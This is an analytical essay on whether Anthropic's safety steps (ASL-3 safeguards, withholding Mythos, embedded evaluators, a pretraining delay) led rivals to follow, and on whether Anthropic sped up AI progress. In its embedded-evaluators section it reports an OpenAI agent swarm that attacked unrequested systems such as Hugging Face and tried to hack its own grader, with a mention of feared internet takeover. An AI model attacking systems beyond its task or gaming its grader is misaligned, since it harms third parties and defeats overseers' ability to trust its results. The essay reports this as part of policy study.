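Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. If the race to the top was working, rivals should have added similar safeguards soon afterwards, including those that had shown little interest in the subject before.

The table shows when the main American competitors took, or first described, comparable steps.

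| Company | Model | Date | Days after ASL-3 | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 36 days before | Added a monitor for biological and chemical risks |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 56 | Applied the safeguards for its High biological threshold, as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 71 | Added precautions after the model set off an early warning |
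| xAI | Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 90 | Described filters for biological and chemical weapons in a late model card |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 321 | Described protections in its first Safety & Preparedness Report |

Three of Anthropic's four main competitors took or described such steps within about three months, but OpenAI had put its first monitor into use five weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The order of events doesn't prove influence, since by that test Anthropic was following OpenAI.

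It's more likely that both companies had anticipated the same problem. Anthropic had published its research on classifiers by early February 2025. Later that month, OpenAI warned that its models were nearly able to help novices create known biological threats. The leading models were improving at similar rates, so it isn't surprising that several companies' biology tests gave worrying results in the same half-year. By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks that set out how to respond to such results.

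On the clock described above, OpenAI's lag is zero days instead of 56. OpenAI first treated a model as having reached its High biological threshold in July, and it applied the safeguards on the day it released that model, as one would expect from a company following its own rules. It appears to work the same way now. For a model update in August 2026, OpenAI chose the safeguards by checking what the new models could do against the thresholds in its framework. However, OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached a threshold. An outside estimate of that date would be better, because a company that declares a threshold late will appear to have responded promptly.

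Anthropic may still have influenced OpenAI. OpenAI's thresholds come from a framework it published in 2023, three months after Anthropic's. If Anthropic's example helped produce that framework, it also helped produce the 2025 safeguards. Anthropic's published research on classifiers may have helped too. Both would have influenced how OpenAI prepared, but Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 probably made little difference to OpenAI, which would have needed its own safeguards ready for July anyway.

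The best place to look for imitation is a company that had a capable model and was slow to act. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a model card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. xAI published the card six weeks later. This looks like the kind of peer pressure that a race to the top needs, although it came from OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But xAI may have had the filters running from the start, in which case the criticism only led it to disclose them.

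Meta was much slower. In 2025 it was still releasing its main models as open weights, which anyone could download and modify. Filters like Anthropic's don't work on such models. OpenAI explains in a document about its own open models that once they are released, a determined attacker can retrain them to stop refusing, and the developer can neither add new protections nor take the model back. A company whose business depends on releasing open weights can't match ASL-3 without giving up part of that business. So the safeguard spread first among the companies that had to give up the least to adopt it. This fits the simple rule about costs and benefits.

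There is some evidence that Anthropic loses business when it goes further than its rivals on safety. In October 2026 Amodei replied to a critic with a list of decisions that had cost the company money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his remark that Claude's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this to sell their own products. He said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, which is a good reason for the strictness. But a rival that wins customers by telling them Claude refuses too much has a reason to stay less strict. If this happens often, competition will push companies to have some biological safeguards but discourage very strong ones.

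### Holding back Mythos

The second case concerns Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic had such models in February 2026 but released them to the public only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, who could use the models to find and fix flaws.

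Amodei estimates that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Restricting sales of its best model for four months would also have cost the company a lot of revenue. Since Amodei believes the race to the top works better when Anthropic is ahead, giving up part of its lead also meant giving up some influence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the decisions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them hard for the public to see, forced the decision. Although he doesn't say that Mythos was one of these cases, Anthropic might, for example, have lacked the computing power to serve a large new model to everybody in February. If so, the restriction cost Anthropic less than it appears to have, and is a weaker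 example of a company choosing safety over sales. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how much spare computing capacity it had at the time.

In a race to the top, a rival with a comparable model would also limit access until its safeguards were ready, rather than release the model quickly and take the customers Anthropic was turning away.

In February 2026, OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security professionals fewer restrictions. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. A week later, OpenAI expanded its programme and added a version of GPT-5.4 for defensive work. The expansion may have been a response to Mythos, but OpenAI already had the programme and would have had its own reasons to expand it as its models improved.

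Later in April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested it and found it about as good at cyberattack tasks as the preview version of Mythos. So while Anthropic was withholding Mythos, its closest competitor was selling a model with similar abilities in this area. OpenAI may have had no reason to wait because its safeguards were ready sooner, or it may have accepted weaker ones. The release dates don't show which explanation is right, but a test of both companies' cyber safeguards by the same experts could.

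Either way, OpenAI followed Anthropic in giving defenders special access but not in making everyone else wait. Special access costs little and pleases important customers, while making others wait is expensive. OpenAI did act cautiously over Astra four months later, but by then it was applying a rule it had written for itself.

Companies without a comparable model had nothing to hold back, so their behavior is not evidence for or against the prediction. At the time, perhaps two or three developers in the world could have confirmed or refuted it, which limits how much anyone can learn from the Mythos case.

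The number has since grown. In early October 2026 Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model and four months after it released one to the public. Anthropic favors restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so it has some interest in describing Chinese models as a serious threat. But describing a competitor's product as nearly as good as its own also goes against its commercial interest.

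If the comparison is right, Anthropic's restraint gave only temporary protection. For about half of those eight months, defenders had Mythos and the public didn't. The value of that head start depends on how many serious flaws the partners fixed before attackers could get similar help elsewhere. Fixing even a few flaws in widely used software might have justified the delay, since attackers couldn't then use GLM-5.3 to exploit them.

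The near-match also shows where the race to the top is weakest. Z.ai competes with Anthropic for few recruits, and some of its customers choose it because its models are cheap or easy to modify. Z.ai has usually released its models as open weights, and users can strip the safeguards from any model released that way. An attacker who finds Claude too strict can then use GLM instead.

Holding Mythos back might have slowed Z.ai down in one way, by preventing it from distilling the model. If GLM-5.3 owes some of its ability to Claude's outputs, a February release would have sped up its development. If Z.ai built GLM-5.3 without using Claude's outputs, the four-month delay made no difference to its progress. The public evidence doesn't show which is true.

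### The promise of embedded evaluators

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also tried to hack the program grading its work. The damage was minor, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months.

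Outside testers had little chance of preventing this. They have often examined a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An outsider who sees only the model can't judge these.

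In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, which suggests he didn't expect Anthropic's example to be enough.

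The commitment is expensive. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic also risks outsiders discovering things that embarrass it.

### How far rivals had already opened up

Outside testing was not new, so it would be wrong to credit Anthropic with all the testing rivals now allow. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given METR, Apollo Research and others early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described such assessments as a protection against blind spots.

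In early 2026 METR ran a pilot exercise on the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). All four were therefore giving outsiders some internal access six months before Anthropic made its commitment. Anthropic's commitment added letting outsiders stay, see how the company trains its models and talk to the people who train them.

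### OpenAI's promise and what followed

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to his company too. Amodei had published his essay no more than 11 days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's pledge.

OpenAI's promise is the clearest sign in these three cases that Anthropic influenced a rival. OpenAI probably wanted to do something because the attack on Hugging Face was its own failure and it needed to reassure people, but Anthropic's pledge explains why it made this particular promise. The attack had been public since at least the start of August, so OpenAI had at least six weeks in which to make the promise. It did so only after Anthropic had, and in almost the same words.

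OpenAI has delivered something more modest. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with OpenAI: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies what goes on inside them. The table compares two of these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic, which began in October.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
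| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Ongoing, under Anthropic's commitment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic decides what to redact, within set categories, but can't veto findings | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on unreleased models |

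EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the terms for METR. Apollo Research is also sending six people, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

METR will look more deeply at one part of OpenAI's work, its largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well), and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

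Critics have focused on the limits to the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. This would probably make an employee hesitate to report something awkward. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

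In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before its pilot began, Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. OpenAI has partly matched Anthropic on access. It compares better on resources, since it has brought in four organisations with different skills. Nobody can yet judge whether the findings affect either company's decisions, because neither has had long enough to act on them or ignore them.

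OpenAI reached these agreements about nine weeks after Altman's promise. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators, came between the two. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its programme as meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The programme is also closer to the accord than to Altman's promise, which went further. So Anthropic may have influenced what OpenAI promised in September more than what it delivered in November.

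### What the evaluators could report

METR's first results show that Anthropic's own arrangement also has limits. As an outside reviewer, METR examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that AI might automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It said the report's own evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

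With deeper access, METR reached a more worrying conclusion about later models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. NPR reports that METR's findings about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation. It counts in favor of the arrangement that Anthropic allowed METR to publish these conclusions, since a company would prefer to announce such findings itself, if at all.

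In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. METR was free to say that the redactions mattered and to describe roughly what was missing, so readers at least know what they have to take on trust.

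Secrecy makes embedded evaluators harder for rivals to copy well. If Anthropic is ahead, competitors could use the details of how it works, so it has to hide more of them. The evaluators can then tell the public whether to worry but can't show why. Other companies learn that Anthropic has given outsiders access, but not much about what makes that access good. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic does set out conditions that rivals could copy, such as relevant expertise and no shares in the company being evaluated.

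### Companies that have only endorsed the idea

Among frontier developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have announced embedded evaluators so far. Google, Meta and xAI endorsed outside checks when they signed the White House accord, which includes independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message as telling the companies to police themselves.

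Google DeepMind had been moving in a different direction. In July its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led standards body to test frontier models independently, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026). Such a body might be more independent than evaluators who need a company's permission, although it would probably see less of training. If Google DeepMind prefers another route to the same end, it would be unfair to say it ignored Anthropic's example. But at present it has a proposal and a pilot, while Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements with named evaluators.

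Less than three months have passed since Anthropic made its commitment, so it's too early to say that the other companies won't follow. Google DeepMind published a framework eight months after Anthropic did, and Meta took 17 months. But the pressure is much stronger now than in 2023, so another year of silence would be stronger evidence that they won't follow than it would have been then.

Partial matches by rivals are more useful here than they were for biological safeguards. A terrorist who can't get help from Claude can try another company's model, but an evaluator who catches a dangerous training run at OpenAI reduces the risk from OpenAI whatever xAI does. Even the limited access OpenAI has granted might let evaluators do this, if they look in the right place.

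Transluce's pilot is due to finish in January 2027, and Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it declined. The two organisations then intend to carry out a more complete assessment, with broader and deeper access. If OpenAI grants that access when no law requires it and it is more than the accord's terms require, that would be better evidence of a race to the top than Altman's promise was.

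## Release pace and the growth of capabilities

Even if Anthropic's example has improved safety, its presence could still have done more harm than good if it brought dangerous AI forward by too much. In the invented example above, losing somewhere between two and fourteen months of preparation was enough to cancel the gain.

The pace of AI is easier to observe than its safety. Companies announce models on known dates, and outsiders soon test them. But most of the industry has sped up at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the speedup Anthropic caused.

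### How Anthropic could speed up the field

Critics have at least five different mechanisms in mind, and each would leave a different trace.

| Channel | Observable sign | Why the sign could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic releases the most capable model | A long wait before another company matches it | A rival may already have an equally good model it hasn't released |
| OpenAI and Google hurry to respond | Earlier launches or shorter testing soon after news from Anthropic | They may be responding to each other |
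| Anthropic proves that a product sells | Rivals bring out similar products | Rivals can see the same demand for themselves |
| Anthropic draws in capital | Investment in the whole industry rises, not just Anthropic's share | ChatGPT drew in investors too |
| Chinese developers train on Claude's outputs | Chinese models catch up faster when Claude is easy to copy | They can copy other American models instead |

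Claude Code, a program that lets Claude write and edit software with little supervision, shows how the third channel might work. Anthropic released it in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool after about seven weeks, and Google did after about four months. But OpenAI had offered coding models since 2021, so it may already have been working toward such a tool.

### ChatGPT and the unreleased Claude

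Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but chose not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November that year, and Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023. Anthropic's defenders call this restraint, since the company passed up a chance to start the chatbot boom and attract the investment that would have followed.

Anthropic's critics say that Claude hurried OpenAI anyway. The main source is a November 2023 article in The Atlantic by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, who talked to ten current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 when rumours spread inside the company that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Three people who were there said that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. They put a chat interface on an existing model, GPT-3.5.

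This is good evidence about the order of events and weaker evidence about the motive. The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't quote any decision-maker saying that Anthropic was the reason. OpenAI's leaders gave their staff a different reason: they wanted to learn how people use a chatbot before GPT-4 came out. In process-tracing terms, the report falls short of a smoking gun. In 2023, a critic suspected that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but gave that explanation only about a 30% chance.

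If the rumour was decisive, Anthropic brought the boom forward by three and a half months at most, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and would presumably have put it in a chatbot. If preparation works as quickly as Gan assumes, losing that much time would roughly cancel the gain in the earlier example. That figure may overstate the harm, though. If every later model also arrived three and a half months early, researchers had just as long to study each one, although governments and everyone else outside the industry had less time to prepare.

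Amodei rejected the blame in a 2023 podcast interview, saying that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" and that Google's reaction to ChatGPT might have mattered ten times more. He has a point about Google, whose leaders treated ChatGPT as an emergency. But OpenAI may have launched ChatGPT early because of Anthropic, in which case Anthropic contributed indirectly to Google's reaction.

Some critics point to the founders' earlier work at OpenAI on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, the finding that larger models improve predictably. That work may have sped up AI more than anything Anthropic did later. But it doesn't count against Anthropic under Amodei's test, because it would have happened even if nobody had founded the company.

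### The understanding about the frontier

For several years, many people who followed Anthropic believed that it would not push the frontier of capabilities. One person who spoke to Amodei in October 2022 came away thinking that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only its second-best ones. Others heard no such promise, including an employee who recalled thinking, before joining, that the strategy was to consider each release carefully.

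Amodei's public remarks supported the first reading, though he didn't quite commit to it. He said in 2023 that companies shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than anyone else's. Anthropic was more ambitious with investors, telling them in a pitch document from around the same time, which leaked, that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

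Anthropic then released Claude 3 in early 2024 and advertised it as better than its rivals' models. Some people who had relied on the understanding were angry and argued that Anthropic was either exaggerating or doing what it had led them to believe it wouldn't do. Defenders replied that Claude 3 had only caught up with GPT-4, which was a year old.

The Epoch Capabilities Index supports the defenders on that narrow point. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 and the original GPT-4 scores 126.2, and the uncertainty in each score is several times larger than the difference between them. The defence stopped applying in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130.0 compared with 128.8 for GPT-4o.

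By 2026 the old informal understanding about pace no longer held. Amodei openly says that leading makes the race to the top work better, and Zarkesh writes that Anthropic came to see it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The company could fairly answer that it never made a written promise. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ignore informal assurances about pace when they judge any AI company.

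### Release intervals and testing times

Epoch AI also records the release date of each model it scores, so readers can count how often a company beat its own previous best. This count measures major releases better than version numbers do, because companies choose version numbers for marketing reasons.

| Company | New bests in 2024 | New bests in 2025 | New bests in January–July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
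| Anthropic | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Anthropic went from releasing a new best model every four months to releasing one about every seven and a half weeks, while OpenAI released one roughly every ten weeks throughout. These figures don't show Anthropic making OpenAI release better models more often. However, the count stops before the busy autumn of 2026 and leaves out Mythos for the period when Anthropic was restricting access to it.

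New industry-wide records became more frequent. One came every 65 days on average from September 2024 to October 2025, and every 41 days from then until June 2026. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records over the whole period, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one.

Information on testing times is harder to find. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check o3 for dangerous capabilities, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. The newspaper named Google, Meta and xAI as the companies OpenAI was racing, but not Anthropic.

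That is some of the best evidence that competition made a company less careful, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic was responsible. No comparable series exists for Anthropic or Google. If companies published when testers first got each model and when it was released, anyone could check whether testing gets shorter after a rival's launch.

### How fast capabilities have grown

Since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year.

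More frequent releases can look like faster progress, because each new model reveals gains that would otherwise have stayed hidden for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adjusted for this by connecting record scores with a sloping line instead of a flat one. It also fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and compared how well each predicted the later scores. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, and two separate straight lines described it best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Those three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks with few attempts allowed, showed no sign of a speed-up.

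It isn't clear exactly when progress sped up. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change in April 2024, shortly after Anthropic released Claude 3. It also found a smaller change on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, in October 2024, the month after OpenAI released o1. Depending on which date they chose, people could blame either Anthropic or OpenAI for the acceleration. The dates are half a year apart, so they can't be used to settle who reacted to whom.

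In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the 14-point trend had continued from Anthropic's previous record in June, the best score would have been about 168, so Fable 5.2 was nearly five months ahead of the trend.

### What a record doesn't show

Without Fable 5.2, the public frontier would have reached almost the same place in the same month, so Anthropic did not move the field forward by five months. Epoch AI reported on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released the model, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, and OpenAI can't have built a model like that in a week.

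The time another company took to match each record Anthropic set suggests an upper limit on the size of the first channel.

| Anthropic's record | Released | Score | Best earlier score by a rival | Time until a rival matched it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 126.2 | 40 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 128.8 | 84 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 | More than seven weeks |
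| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 169 | About a week |

These times shouldn't be added together, because once a rival catches up, the frontier is back where it would have been without Anthropic, unless Anthropic's record made the rival work faster. Without Anthropic's own models, the public frontier would therefore have been behind by weeks or a few months at a time. The record has passed from one company to another twelve times since March 2023, according to Globaia, a website that plots Epoch AI's data. This also suggests that no company's models were indispensable.

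Anthropic's greater potential for harm was in pressuring its rivals, and measuring that pressure requires looking at the rivals themselves. If Anthropic's success made OpenAI hurry, OpenAI's models should have started improving faster after Anthropic became a serious threat, and faster than they would have otherwise.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, made a useful start by splitting the index by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024. Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. So the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI and its reasoning models, and Anthropic joined in about a year later. This makes it difficult to blame Anthropic for the first speed-up, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did take the record from OpenAI three months before o1 appeared.

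The data don't settle whether OpenAI sped up after Anthropic did. OpenAI's best score rose at about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then at 21 points a year until April 2026, as the critics would predict. But OpenAI's next main model, in July, scored no higher than April's. Including those three months lowers the later rate to 15 points a year and removes most of the effect, so quoting either of the later rates without the other would be misleading.

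To tell whether Anthropic's models push OpenAI to release sooner, we would need OpenAI's internal schedules. If OpenAI had moved a planned release from June to April after seeing Claude's results, that would be strong evidence of pressure, while a schedule that stayed the same when Anthropic took the lead would be strong evidence against it. Google's schedules would also help, because Google has more money and more business outside AI and may react differently.

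On the same index, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored about the same as OpenAI's best models had almost seven months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was four and a half months behind. Distillation could explain some of the catching up, but so could better research or more chips. If Chinese progress slowed when Anthropic made its models harder to copy, that would suggest that distilling Claude in particular had helped.

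### Other causes of speed

ChatGPT's success is the obvious explanation for the rush of AI releases in 2023, because it showed technology companies and investors all at once that people wanted such a product. Anthropic may have influenced when ChatGPT launched, but it didn't create the public demand for it.

Spending and computing power have grown enormously since then, but they don't translate simply into progress. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got a better model with less computing power by putting more effort into post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than people tend to assume.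 Better methods spread between companies more easily than data centres do, so a discovery at Anthropic could speed up other companies even if its spending did not.

AI-assisted research is now the cause of faster progress that worries people most. Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads METR's findings about Anthropic as showing that the research labour AI adds has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. If that is right, each leading company can accelerate by using its own models, and would do so with or without Anthropic. Zarkesh complains that Anthropic pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI-assisted research.

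The size of the recent acceleration depends a lot on how one fits the trend lines. Anthropic estimated that its progress became 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models in several ways and thought it fitted a single jump, when Mythos arrived, followed by a more moderate acceleration.

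OpenAI's recent progress has the same problem. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, solved the problem around March, and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the jump had little to do with AI doing research and nothing in particular to do with Anthropic, and OpenAI can't repeat it.

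Rivalry between states pushes in the same direction. Amodei says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and American officials would almost certainly worry about China even if Anthropic didn't exist.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have been the main cause of acceleration before late 2025, because its models were rarely ahead and other companies' successes explain the big changes. Since then it has been strong enough to put real pressure on OpenAI and Google. Nobody outside those companies can yet say how much difference that pressure has made.

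### Evidence of restraint

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

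The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta AI, along with senior people at Google. Their agreement is impressive, but it isn't clear that Anthropic led anybody to it, since people at different companies were watching the same models improve. The statement also isn't binding. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

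Four months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving capabilities to projects such as alignment.

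At the usual rate of 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on the Epoch index. If Anthropic is now improving at 29 points a year, as METR's graph suggests, it is 3.3 points. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a real sacrifice but not a crippling one, since both figures are smaller than Fable 5.2's five-point lead over the previous record.

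Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a new model and would spend the time on post-training, as it might have done anyway. Anthropic does have a stronger model than Fable 5.2. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's own charts include unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model scores markedly higher. Another commenter replied that faking such a public pause would invite whistleblowers. METR's evaluators, who have been inside Anthropic since October, might settle the question by finding out whether the company had a run ready to start in November and what it used the computers for instead.

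The delay is also a test of the race to the top. If Anthropic's example influences competitors as Amodei says, OpenAI or Google should eventually postpone one of their own training runs without an incident forcing them to.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 22 November, eight days before Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would train a model past a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

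GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has now reached a loss below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7, which gives some idea of where a limit might be set.

AI companies guard these figures closely, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. It may still suit OpenAI, because a limit on loss affects each company differently and a company would be unlikely to propose the limit that hurt it most.

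Anthropic had some influence here. When Pachocki wrote that shared safety measures were urgent, he linked to Amodei's September essay, so he knew of Anthropic's proposal and wanted readers to see a connection. But OpenAI's chief executive tied the disclosure to the White House accord, and Pachocki had signed the employees' statement in July. The link is enough to pass a hoop test, which means it keeps the case for Anthropic's influence plausible but does little to confirm it.

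Influence then ran the other way, from OpenAI to Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their losses too. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), saying that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI. Anthropic took twelve days to match OpenAI. The example is about as clear as such cases get, because OpenAI took a step that was to its own disadvantage and Anthropic named that step as its reason for following.

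### Matching, or talking past each other

Anthropic matched the disclosure but not the proposal. Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. First, it doesn't measure progress from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137. Second, companies can shift the loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. Third, a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

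In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would rather track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants more attention paid to how much of the work of building new models AI does, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

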